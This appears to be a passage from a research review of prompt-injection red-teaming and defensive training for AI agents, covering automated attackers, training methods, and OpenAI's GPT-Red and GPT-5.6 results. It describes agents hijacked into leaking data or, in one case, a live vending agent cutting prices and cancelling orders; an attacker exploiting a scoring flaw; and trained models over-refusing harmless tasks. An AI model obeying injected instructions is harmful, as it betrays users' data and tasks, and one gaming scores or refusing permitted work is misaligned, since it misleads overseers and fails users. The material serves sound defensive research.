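Xiong and colleagues measured the value of this learning by running SIR with and without it, each time allowing up to ten attempts per case. Learning raised the success rate from 34% to 54% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 10% to 24% on Opus 4.8 and from 8% to 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures are imprecise because there were only 50 cases per model. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's 24%, for example, runs from 14% to 37%.

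The researchers then froze the library and tried it once on each of 50 cases with a new user task. Compared with the starting principles alone, the library raised success from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. SIR had therefore learned more than how to repeat particular attacks, although the new cases still used comments on the same forum.

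| System | How it learns | What the target agent received | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Atlas attacker | Reinforcement learning | Web pages and emails; use of images not stated | No rates published |
| PIMiner | Strategy library built from successes and failures | Mostly text; 5 of the 21 test scenarios from the public competition took place in a browser | Within ten attempts on those 21 scenarios: Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.2%, GPT-5.1 61.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 42.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 4.8% |
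| SIR | Principles drawn from failures | Screenshots showing typed forum comments | Within ten attempts on 50 cases: Claude Opus 4.6 54%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 28%, Claude Opus 4.8 24% |

Of the three, only SIR has published results entirely from agents working on screenshots, but the injection was ordinary typed text. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's later automated attacker has had less training on tasks that combine text with other media. For text written inside images, the best evidence on automated attacks still comes from the adaptive attacker that Chen and colleagues tested on commercial models.

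### People and programs compared

In November 2025 Anthropic wrote that human security researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". It used both: an adaptive program that had 100 attempts per test environment, and people in an internal red team and outside competitions.

Nasr and colleagues had made the most direct comparison a month earlier, on 29 text scenarios. Together, the participants in their competition broke all 29, while an automated search broke 69%. But the competition had more than 500 participants, and the search ran only once on each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison therefore favours a large group of people over an automated search, but not the typical individual.

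Wang and colleagues suggest a very different ranking. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner succeeded on its first attempt in 28.6% of scenarios, and they contrast this with 1.0% for the people in Gray Swan's competition. The two rates are not directly comparable. PIMiner's rate weights each of 21 scenarios equally, and PIMiner had already practised on Sonnet 4.5 with other scenarios from the same competition. The human rate includes every attempt by every participant, from experts to beginners, and many attempts were early drafts.

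Success rates are a poor measure of creativity. Dziemian and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and found five groups of them. In four of the groups, a single participant had written every attack. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Xiong and colleagues also drew on strategies from the competition when they wrote the starting principles for SIR, an automated system.

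A result OpenAI reported a month after Anthropic's statement counts against the word "consistently". OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, which is good evidence that a program can find attacks people have missed. It does not show which of them finds more, because OpenAI did not report what the human team found and the program missed, and the program had the advantage of seeing the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's claim remains plausible for skilled people looking for new kinds of attack, but the later evidence does not establish it. None of these comparisons concerns attacks hidden in images.

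Many automated attackers do not cover every known injection technique, although this should be easier for programs than for people. Damianakis and Psounis compared several automated attackers on text scenarios, using a published classification of 34 techniques. Given equal compute, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 84.1% of the scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Its successful attacks used only 21 of the techniques, and one technique appeared in more than 99% of those attacks. The researchers' own program, which works through the whole classification, succeeded in only 42.9% of the scenarios but did so with 31 techniques.

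That result partly reflects the choice of measure, because the program searches the same classification that the researchers use to score it. On a measure of variety that does not depend on the classification, PIMiner did as well or better across the full set of scenarios. Human coverage is uneven too. In Gray Swan's competition, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and everyone could choose which scenarios to attack. Variety matters to the developer because a model trained on many versions of one attack may learn to resist only that attack.

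Neither human nor automated red-teaming is always cheaper. The competition's prizes came to less than $5 per successful attack, not counting staff or the cost of running the models. Wang and colleagues estimate that querying the target models while PIMiner built its library cost about $20, assuming the user already pays for the attacking model, and that reinforcement learning could cost more than $100 for a target such as GPT-5. Computer-use agents cost more to attack because every attempt is a long task with many screenshots. One round of SIR's attacks on 50 cases cost about $25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $250 with Opus 4.8, almost all of it for running the agent under attack.

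The strongest argument for automation is that a developer can run the same program, with the same budget, on every new version of a model. A competition is harder to repeat because the participants change and learn from earlier rounds. However, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search gave quite different results between runs, so a single run is not a reliable measure.

People also need to check automated results. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without mounting a meaningful attack. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand before reporting them.

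## Training a model on the attacks found

A red team's report shows where a model fails, but to train on those failures, a developer also needs examples of what the model should have done. The café receipt needs only one short answer, while an agent that files an expense claim in twenty steps needs a correct example of every step.

The target responses for this training usually come from the model itself. The developer removes the injection, records what the original model does on the clean task, and trains the model to do the same when the injection is present, as in Wallace and colleagues' training on conflicting instructions. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores each successful attack as three items: the user's task, the attacker's task and the injected text that made the agent carry out the attacker's task.

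*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which Google used for Gemini. The researchers generated a large set of conversations that varied in the tools used, the earlier messages and the private data at stake. Automated attackers then found injections that worked in those conversations. Finally, the researchers ran the model again with a warning in its prompt, and kept only the answers in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. Training on those answers teaches the model to ignore injections even without the warning.

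### Three ways to train

Supervised fine-tuning makes the recorded answer more likely. Let H′ₜ be everything the agent has seen by step t, including the injection, and aₜ the step that the original model took on the clean task. Training changes the model's weights to reduce

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ),

where π(aₜ | H′ₜ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct step. A correct step with a probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to this sum, and one with a probability of 10% adds about 2.3, so the steps that the injection disrupts most count for most. StruQ, a defence for text published in 2025, uses this method. It also gives untrusted data its own message type, so that the model has a consistent sign of which text to treat as data.

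Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model the wrong answer, whereas preference optimisation shows it both. SecAlign and its successor Meta SecAlign, which also train on text, pair the answer to the user's request (y₊) with the answer to the injected request (y₋). If x′ is the input with the injection, π₀ the original model and π the model in training, the method calculates

m = β [ log (π(y₊|x′) / π₀(y₊|x′)) − log (π(y₋|x′) / π₀(y₋|x′)) ]

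and reduces −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The value of m rises as the right answer gains probability and the hijacked answer loses it, both relative to the original model. The constant β controls how closely the new model stays to the original, which helps it keep its other abilities.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answer. The model attempts the attacked task several times, and a program scores each attempt. He and colleagues use the reward

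r = U(1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. For the receipt, only an answer that gives the total and leaves out the loyalty card earns a 1. The method then compares each attempt with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight earn the reward, those two score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6, and training makes the actions in the two good attempts more likely. If all eight fail, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that attack.

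In a short description from November 2025, Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning to train Claude, exposing the model to injections in simulated web content and rewarding it for identifying them and refusing to comply. The description does not mention a reward for finishing the user's task, which matters when a model can avoid an attack simply by stopping.

### What training did for Gemini

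Google's study is one of the few in which a large developer has published attack success rates from before and after such training. It covers only text and uses models from 2025. The attacker wanted the model to send out the user's passport number, by email in one scenario and through a calendar event in the other. The training data included attacks that misused the email tool but none that misused the calendar tool, so the calendar scenario is a held-out test.

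Three automated attackers searched for injections against each model. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and Actor Critic write ordinary sentences and revise them, while Beam Search looks for strings of seemingly random tokens. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the attack worked.

| Scenario and attacker | Gemini 2.0, no defences | Gemini 2.5, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
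| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that training reduced the average attack success rate by about 47%, measured in percentage points (from 89% to 42%). Much of the reduction came from Beam Search becoming less successful. For the two attackers that write ordinary sentences, the average fell from about 91% to 62%, and TAP remained almost as successful as before on the calendar tool.

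The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. If so, the training helped more than the table shows.

Before running these adaptive attacks, the researchers had replayed 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, involving five tools absent from the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one, and the researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. The training carried over to new tools, but an attacker who searched for new injections could still succeed.

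In the hardest case, a warning worked better than training. When the researchers added an instruction after the untrusted text telling Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. However, the warning would also hinder users who want the model to share such information with someone they trust.

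Training on attacks did not noticeably harm Gemini's general usefulness. The trained model matched other leading models of the time on a public leaderboard where people compare models' answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the training is worth doing as one layer of defence but will not make a model immune.

### A larger haul and a weaker defence

In November 2026, He et al. tested whether a red team that finds more attacks produces a safer model, using text-based agents. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

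The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning. They then attacked both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three methods not used in training. One was a fixed attack. The other two, including TAP, were adaptive and had up to about 250 attempts per task. For each copy, the researchers reported the result of the most successful method. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with 19 of the 40 tasks hijacked (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy.

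They repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested a third collection from their own attack program, part of a system called PIPETTE. The table shows how many of 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that each model completed without an attack.

| Attacks used in training | Method | Qwen3-4B: hijacked | Qwen3-4B: ordinary tasks | Llama-3.1-8B: hijacked | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary tasks |
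|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 61.9% | – | 40.2% |
| RL-Hammer | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 54.6% | 10 | 29.9% |
| PISmith | Reinforcement learning | 19 | 60.8% | 11 | 25.8% |
| PIPETTE | Reinforcement learning | 8 | 59.8% | 4 | 35.1% |
| RL-Hammer | Supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 49.5% | 6 | 15.5% |
| PISmith | Supervised fine-tuning | 5 | 53.6% | 8 | 16.5% |
| PIPETTE | Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 58.8% | 2 | 29.9% |

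PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but two of those differences amount to only one or two tasks, so the finding depends heavily on the third, 19 tasks against 11. Even that gap is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level if the results are treated as two independent samples of 40. The test was also deliberately hard. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates would probably be lower on a typical set of tasks.

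PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, and gave the strongest defence in every set-up, so the results do not show that a large collection is harmful in itself.

### Variety of technique

He and colleagues think repetition at least partly explains the difference. An attack program rewarded for each success gains little by searching further once it finds a technique that works. Both older programs correct for this using a measure of differences in wording, but RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of such variations would enlarge a collection of attacks without adding new techniques.

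To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a short list of basic techniques, and a second language model rated how well the list explained attacks from a separate set. This score, scaled from 0 to 1, should rise as a program's collection of attacks grows if the program keeps finding new techniques. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell. PIPETTE's attacker reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the same two models.

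PIPETTE uses the same score, E, while it searches for attacks. Its attacker receives a reward for each successful attack, plus an extra reward of 1 − E. The extra reward is 0.1 for an attack that the current list explains almost completely, with a score of 0.9, and 0.8 for one that scores 0.2. The program rebuilds the list as it goes, so the extra reward for a new technique soon becomes small.

This is reasonable evidence for the explanation, but not proof. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgements, and the collections also differed in size and in how the programs sampled their attacks. He and colleagues do not present low variety as the only cause.

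The complete PIPETTE system adds a new training method to the more varied attacks. After training, each of the two adaptive attackers hijacked at most one of the same 40 tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, two with Qwen3.6-27B and four with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The attacker that hijacked four tasks (10%) with GPT-OSS-20B made about 250 attempts per task, and it had hijacked 37 before training. A small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, so a stronger attacker or one with a larger budget might hijack more tasks.

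PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the original model and then trains once, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear only after training. Other developers alternate between attack and defence, as OpenAI does in its GPT-Red programme. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a web agent and an attacker take turns learning in a simulated web, where the attacker places instructions in page content. The agent also trains on clean tasks and on attacks from earlier rounds. Against an attacker model not used in training, the agent's task completion rate rose from 23.00% to 30.72%.

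### Stronger attacks and a better comparison

Meta SecAlign trains on attacks that follow a fixed template, and adaptive attackers later defeated it in 96% of scenarios in tests by Nasr and colleagues. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons for this failure and try to correct both, again using text.

The first is that the template attacks are weak. Their training program therefore tries up to 240 versions of each injection against the current version of the model and trains on the most effective one. This takes a lot of computation, with a model of 8 billion parameters needing 18 hours on 16 high-end chips.

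The second reason lies in the formula for m. It measures progress against the original model's response to the attacked input, and the injection has often already misled that model. A model in training can therefore score well by being somewhat less gullible than a very gullible one. SecPO compares it with the original model's response to the clean input instead, replacing π₀(y|x′) with π₀(y|x), where x is the input without the injection. The new value is

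m_new = m − βΔ,

where Δ measures how far the injection moved the original model towards the hijacked answer. Attacks that misled the original model most now give a lower m, so they have more influence on training.

The researchers tested the trained models with attack methods kept out of training. One adaptive attacker had up to 800 attempts at each of 1,024 test cases. It succeeded at least once in 89.1% of cases against a Llama-3.1-8B trained with Meta SecAlign's method. Training on stronger attacks reduced this to 29.2%, and adding the new formula reduced it to 12.3%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the attacks they had found against the smaller Llama model, and the corresponding rates were 93.7%, 60.9% and 13.3%. A developer can therefore benefit from attacks found against someone else's model.

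The protection also extended from simple question answering to agents. On 80 agent tasks, the same kind of attacker succeeded 8.8% of the time against the trained Qwen model, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign's method. These tests repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model did not resist the attacks entirely on its own.

SecPO found its training attacks with a single search method, yet the model also resisted attacks found by other methods. This is compatible with PIPETTE's emphasis on variety, because SecPO's attacker was instructed to propose diverse injections and had to keep finding new ones as the model improved. The two studies used different attackers and numbers of attempts, so their final success rates are not comparable.

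### Models that learn to stop

Training can also lower the attack success rate by teaching an agent to give up whenever it sees something suspicious. This may explain the drop in ordinary task completion in the last columns of the PIPETTE table. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed only 15.5% of tasks that contained no attack, down from 40.2%.

He and colleagues suggest a different cause for each training method. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a correct sequence of steps but gives it no feedback when it departs from that sequence. If the model starts to refuse whenever a page contains a command, this training doesn't correct it. Web pages and receipts contain many harmless commands, such as "keep this receipt for your records".

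Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the model's own actions, but often only as a single score for the whole task. An agent that ignores the injection but stops early gets zero, and so does an agent that carries out the attack. The two mistakes need opposite corrections, and the score does not show which actions caused either one. Rewarding only resistance to the attack would be worse, because an agent that always stopped would get the highest score.

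PIPETTE's training method addresses this in two ways. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest content contains an instruction and whether every planned action serves the user's task. It also receives a reward for each token y that it writes:

log [ π(y | told to ignore the injection) / π(y | told to obey it) ].

The training program calculates each token's score by running the model on the same context twice, once with each instruction. A token that is twice as likely under the first instruction as under the second scores about +0.7, and one that is half as likely scores about −0.7. These scores give the model feedback on which parts of a long answer were going wrong.

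When rewarded only for the whole task, Qwen3-4B completed 45.5% of users' tasks under a fixed attack and 59.8% of ordinary tasks without one. The two checks raised these rates to 56.9% and 60.8%, and the token rewards raised them to 58.1% and 65.0%. Attack success fell at the same time, from 3.6% to 1.4%. The fully trained model completed only three more of the 97 ordinary tasks than the original model.

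Chen, Peng and colleagues report over-caution in commercial models too. On a text benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plans in response to what it reads, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. They inspected the failures and attribute much of the gap to excessive refusals. Their own trained Qwen model completed 71.7%, the same as before training.

A model can be too strict even if it doesn't refuse. SecPO trains a model to ignore any instruction in untrusted data, which is the right response to the café's sentence but not to the photographed to-do list. Chen, Peng and colleagues say that getting a model to reliably follow such instructions only when the user's request allows it is an open problem.

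### Training on injected images

There is little published evidence on training vision-language models against injected images. In their survey of defences against visual prompt injection, Zhang and colleagues list detectors that inspect the screen, guards that check each action and changes to the agent's prompt, none of which involves retraining the agent.

*Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) retrains an agent that operates phone apps. The researchers compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary tasks and another fine-tuned on attacked versions of those tasks. The attacks placed misleading content in both images and interface text, so the results do not separate the effects of the two.

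Ordinary fine-tuning raised the agent's success rate on clean tasks from 32.3% to 49.5%, but its success rate under attack rose only from 23.0% to 24.9%. The attacks also misled this version most often, in 46.4% of cases, which shows that making an agent better at its job can leave it easier to mislead. The version trained on attacked tasks succeeded 30% of the time under attack, a modest gain of about five percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks still lowered its success rate by almost 21 points.

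The most careful comparison of text and image training concerns a related problem, teaching a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on harmless conflicts between these instructions, such as how many paragraphs an answer should have. They trained one version with the user's requests as typed text, another with pictures of the same text, and a third with an equal mixture. Each version was trained on 7,192 examples.

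The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, a kind of attack unfamiliar to them because their training contained no harmful requests. The table gives success rates against the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters. All versions shown received the same safety instructions in their prompt.

| Training | Request written in an image | Request split between image and text | Request in mirrored text |
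|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| Text only | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| Images only | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| Text and images | 0.0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |

Training on text alone helped with the first two attacks but not the third, while adding images helped with all three. With the larger, 8-billion-parameter model, the trained versions differed less from each other, and all of them did worse on mirrored text than the untrained model with its safety instructions. This may be partly because training made the larger model much better at reading mirrored text, and the rates include only requests the model could read.

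The smaller model had to train on images whose instructions conflicted with the developer's, not just on images of text. When the researchers trained it only on images whose instructions agreed with the developer's, the attack that splits a request succeeded 22.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% after mixed training. Mixed training also caused less over-caution than text training. In a set of typed requests, the larger model answered 91.2% of the harmless ones before training, 87.2% after mixed training and 77.6% after text training.

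These results do not show that the trained models would resist the attack in the café example. Sansoterra and colleagues told the models to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input, and half of the training examples rewarded the model for following them. That makes sense when the user wrote the text in the picture, but if a third party wrote it, the same training might make the model more willing to obey. A developer who wants to prevent indirect injection needs training examples in which the text in the picture conflicts with the user's request.

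### Whether training on text protects against images

The best direct evidence comes from SecPO, and it is encouraging. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained their version of Qwen3.6-27B only on injected text, then attacked it with the adaptive image attack from *Repeat-After-Me*, allowing up to 1,600 attempts. The attacker tried to steal private information, trigger a harmful tool call and take over the OpenClaw agent.

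| Model | Private information | Tool call | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 96% | 80% |
| Trained on text with Meta SecAlign's method | 100% | 77% | 92% |
| Trained on text with SecPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The SecPO model answered 95.2% of ordinary questions about document images correctly, compared with 96.0% for the original, so it had not simply stopped reading images. SecPO shows that training on text can protect a model against written instructions in images, but Meta SecAlign also trained on text and gave almost no protection. SecPO's stronger attacks and its new formula were not tested separately on images, so it is unclear which made the difference.

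The result covers one model and one method of attack. SecPO also assumes that the application marks untrusted content. A photographed receipt is usually tagged as user input, so a developer would have to label the picture separately for the training to apply.

Some apparent protection may come from a vision-language model's original training. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that one such model was between 2 and 300 times less likely to act on instructions in an image than on the same instructions as text, even though it could read the image text perfectly. Like *Repeat-After-Me*, the paper attributes this to models getting little training in following instructions in images. A low success rate for image attacks after text training could therefore be due to this existing difference. That cannot explain SecPO's result, because the same attack had succeeded at least 80% of the time before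 SecPO training.

Adversarial perturbations, which need not contain words, are a separate problem. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) trained a vision-language model on altered text, altered images or both. Training on altered text made the model robust to reworded questions, but robustness to altered images required training on altered images. The study measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to injected instructions, so it is only indirect evidence. Still, a developer who has trained a model only on text has reason to test perturbations separately, even if the model now ignores any instructions written in an image.

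## GPT-Red and GPT-5.6: red-teaming and training in one programme

In July 2026 OpenAI described a programme that combines red-teaming, training and testing, and that uses some attacks delivered through images. Its main part is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and used to train and then test GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-Red* paper gives enough detail to judge the method and the results, although most of the evidence concerns text.

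### What the attacker can change

For indirect injection, OpenAI lets GPT-Red alter only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, because a red-teaming model that could rewrite anything would find attacks that no outsider could carry out. If the agent searches the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the agent is making slides, GPT-Red can add or change a few minor files, such as a downloaded market report. It cannot change files that hold the user's standing instructions to the agent.

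GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content it will alter. It also receives a goal, such as getting the target model to send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. It can test drafts on the target model a limited number of times. In the receipt example, GPT-Red is like a café owner who can change only the receipt but knows what the customer will ask and can practise on a copy of the customer's assistant.

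The paper calls this black-box access, but few outsiders would have so much information about a commercial agent. After a trial, GPT-Red sometimes sees everything the agent did, and often the probability that the model assigned to each token. However, a real attacker could plant instructions in several places, while GPT-Red has to succeed with one.

### Training attacker and defenders together

In self-play training, models improve by competing with each other. One round of GPT-Red's training works as follows:

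1. The training program picks a task, a defender model, a place for the attack and a goal for GPT-Red.
2. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender and revises them. The program discards these trials.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack, and the program checks that it obeys the rules.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. The program scores both models, and reinforcement learning adjusts their weights.

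The paper describes the rewards in words. Let V be 1 if the attack obeys the rules, A be 1 if it reaches the attacker's goal and U be 1 if the defender finishes the user's task. The simplest formulas that fit the description are

r_attacker = VA and r_defender = U(1 − A).

The defender's reward is the one that He and colleagues used, so a defender that stops work receives no reward. In direct injection, where GPT-Red writes a message that conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, one model often gains as much reward as the other loses.

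OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from ones it already used to train its models' ordinary abilities. This gave it a wide range of realistic tasks to attack, and let it train the defenders to resist injections in the kinds of task they would later perform.

To test the idea on a smaller scale, the researchers trained a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker that used direct text injections. The first two attackers did not learn, but the second could revise its attacks after seeing how the defender responded, while the first could not try out its attacks at all. The third trained alongside the defender. Training against the third produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on held-out tests. During training, the attack success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The researchers report no equivalent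 comparison for images.

For the full version of GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The defenders included OpenAI's most robust models up to GPT-5.5. After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. He and colleagues dealt with the same problem by rewarding new techniques. OpenAI instead varied the defenders. If official-looking notices work on one defender but flattery doesn't, and the reverse is true of another, no single attack beats both, so the attacker has to probe each defender for its particular weakness.

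As a demonstration, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders. They then replayed the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted its attacks to the target.

This is only indirect evidence of variety. An attack can also fail on replay by chance, as many did in Gray Swan's public competition. Defenders from one company may also share weaknesses, and the attacker would then not need to look for others. The researchers inspected the final model's attacks and described them as diverse, but a count of distinct techniques would be more informative.

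### The image environments

In the image tasks, GPT-Red can use an image generator and must submit its attack as a picture. It can revise the picture's layout, surrounding content and words before submitting it. The paper describes two kinds of task.

The first uses a computer-use agent that works from screenshots. The researchers choose one region of a web page in advance, such as an advertising banner or a block of user comments, and GPT-Red may alter only that region. The agent then sees the altered page in its next screenshot.

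The second uses an agent that searches the web or retrieves documents. GPT-Red either adds an image to the results or replaces one. An added image might be a poster, map or photograph that appears related to the search. A replacement must preserve the facts, labels and figures that the agent needs for the user's request. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt that included a false web address for sending out data as part of its design.

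The rule about replacements matters for both training and testing. If GPT-Red could remove the total from a receipt, the agent would fail the user's task even if it resisted the injection, and the training program would withhold the reward from an agent that had behaved correctly.

These tasks cover readable text in images, including text that blends in with a plausible document. The paper describes no tasks with adversarial perturbations, so its results are not evidence about those. The tasks resemble the café example because the instruction in the picture comes from a third party and conflicts with the user's request, whereas Sansoterra and colleagues' image training treated words in a picture as the user's own.

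Images were also a smaller part of the programme than text. The researchers write that GPT-Red has had less training on multimodal environments, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and that they plan to expand all three. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise reports that GPT-Red is limited in image-based injection. If GPT-Red's image attacks rarely succeed, the defender may be strong, or GPT-Red may not yet be good at making them.

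### How strong an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a private copy of Gray Swan's competition, using scenarios and goals that differed from those in its training. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to the announcement published with the paper of the same name.

The human figure is hard to interpret. It may be an average over individual human attacks, many of them early drafts, whereas GPT-Red could revise its attack before submitting it. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that all the participants together broke, because they broke even the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35% of scenarios. Access to the target also explains part of the gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human figure when it had to write a single attack and did much better when it could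 test drafts on the target. The researchers warn that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

Two other tests give better evidence that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond its training tasks. On ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

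### Four tests of GPT-5.6

The main results for GPT-5.6 come from four tests with different attacks and different ways of counting.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks and domains, indirect | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | No | More than 50% resisted in every set, and up to 89% |
| Automated exercise, indirect | New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
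| Human attacks, indirect | Attacks from the competition | No | 100% resisted |
| One hard class of direct injection | An automated attacker specialising in that class | No | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

To test GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks, the researchers ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one collection of tasks in each broad area, such as web search, and all agentic coding. This is a demanding test of whether training carries over to harder attacks and unfamiliar work. OpenAI says that labelling errors and ambiguous tasks sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%, but does not say how much of the shortfall they explain.

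In the automated exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks and could revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives average attack success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI divided the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defender. The rates are therefore per attempt and do not show in how many scenarios GPT-Red eventually succeeded.

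The human-written attacks involved agents that used tools through function calls rather than screenshots. The automatic grader recorded one successful attack, but a human reviewer found that this was a grading error, so GPT-5.6 resisted 100% of the attacks. The attackers had written them for older models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

Sol resisted 91.0% of known attacks on search and function calling in the system card's test, compared with 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 42.3% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 had already scored 100% on an easier list of attacks through connected services, so that test could not show whether later models had improved.

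The last test uses attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues discovered this kind of attack at about the same time, and it is an extreme case of the role confusion they described. GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because OpenAI had trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy but not yet on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% may partly reflect other differences between the two models. The paper groups most of its direct-injection tests with attacks that resemble the training data, so the result mainly shows that OpenAI could repair a known weakness.

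### Why the results do not contradict one another

A model can stop 96% of attacks in one test and only 60% in another if the second test contains mostly strong attacks. In an invented example, an attacker prints 1,000 different receipts, each containing an instruction to the model. The model follows the instruction on 20 of the 50 strongest receipts and on 19 of the other 950. It therefore resists about 96% of all the attacks but only 60% of the strongest 50. OpenAI's automated exercise likewise counted every attempt, while its held-out test used attacks deliberately selected for their strength.

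The 100% result comes from a fixed list of old attacks. GPT-Red could change its approach when an attack failed, which helps explain why it still succeeded in scenarios from the same competition.

OpenAI reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. Direct and indirect injection are different problems, and quoting only the direct figure would mislead readers about how vulnerable an agent that reads web pages or receipts is.

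### No separate result for images

None of these figures measures how well GPT-5.6 resists injected images. The paper discusses average results across the held-out attacks and domains and gives no separate rate for screenshots or documents. Gray Swan's competition included eight computer-use scenarios, but OpenAI does not report the automated exercise's results for those scenarios separately. The human attacks came through function calls, and the hard class of direct injection consists of text.

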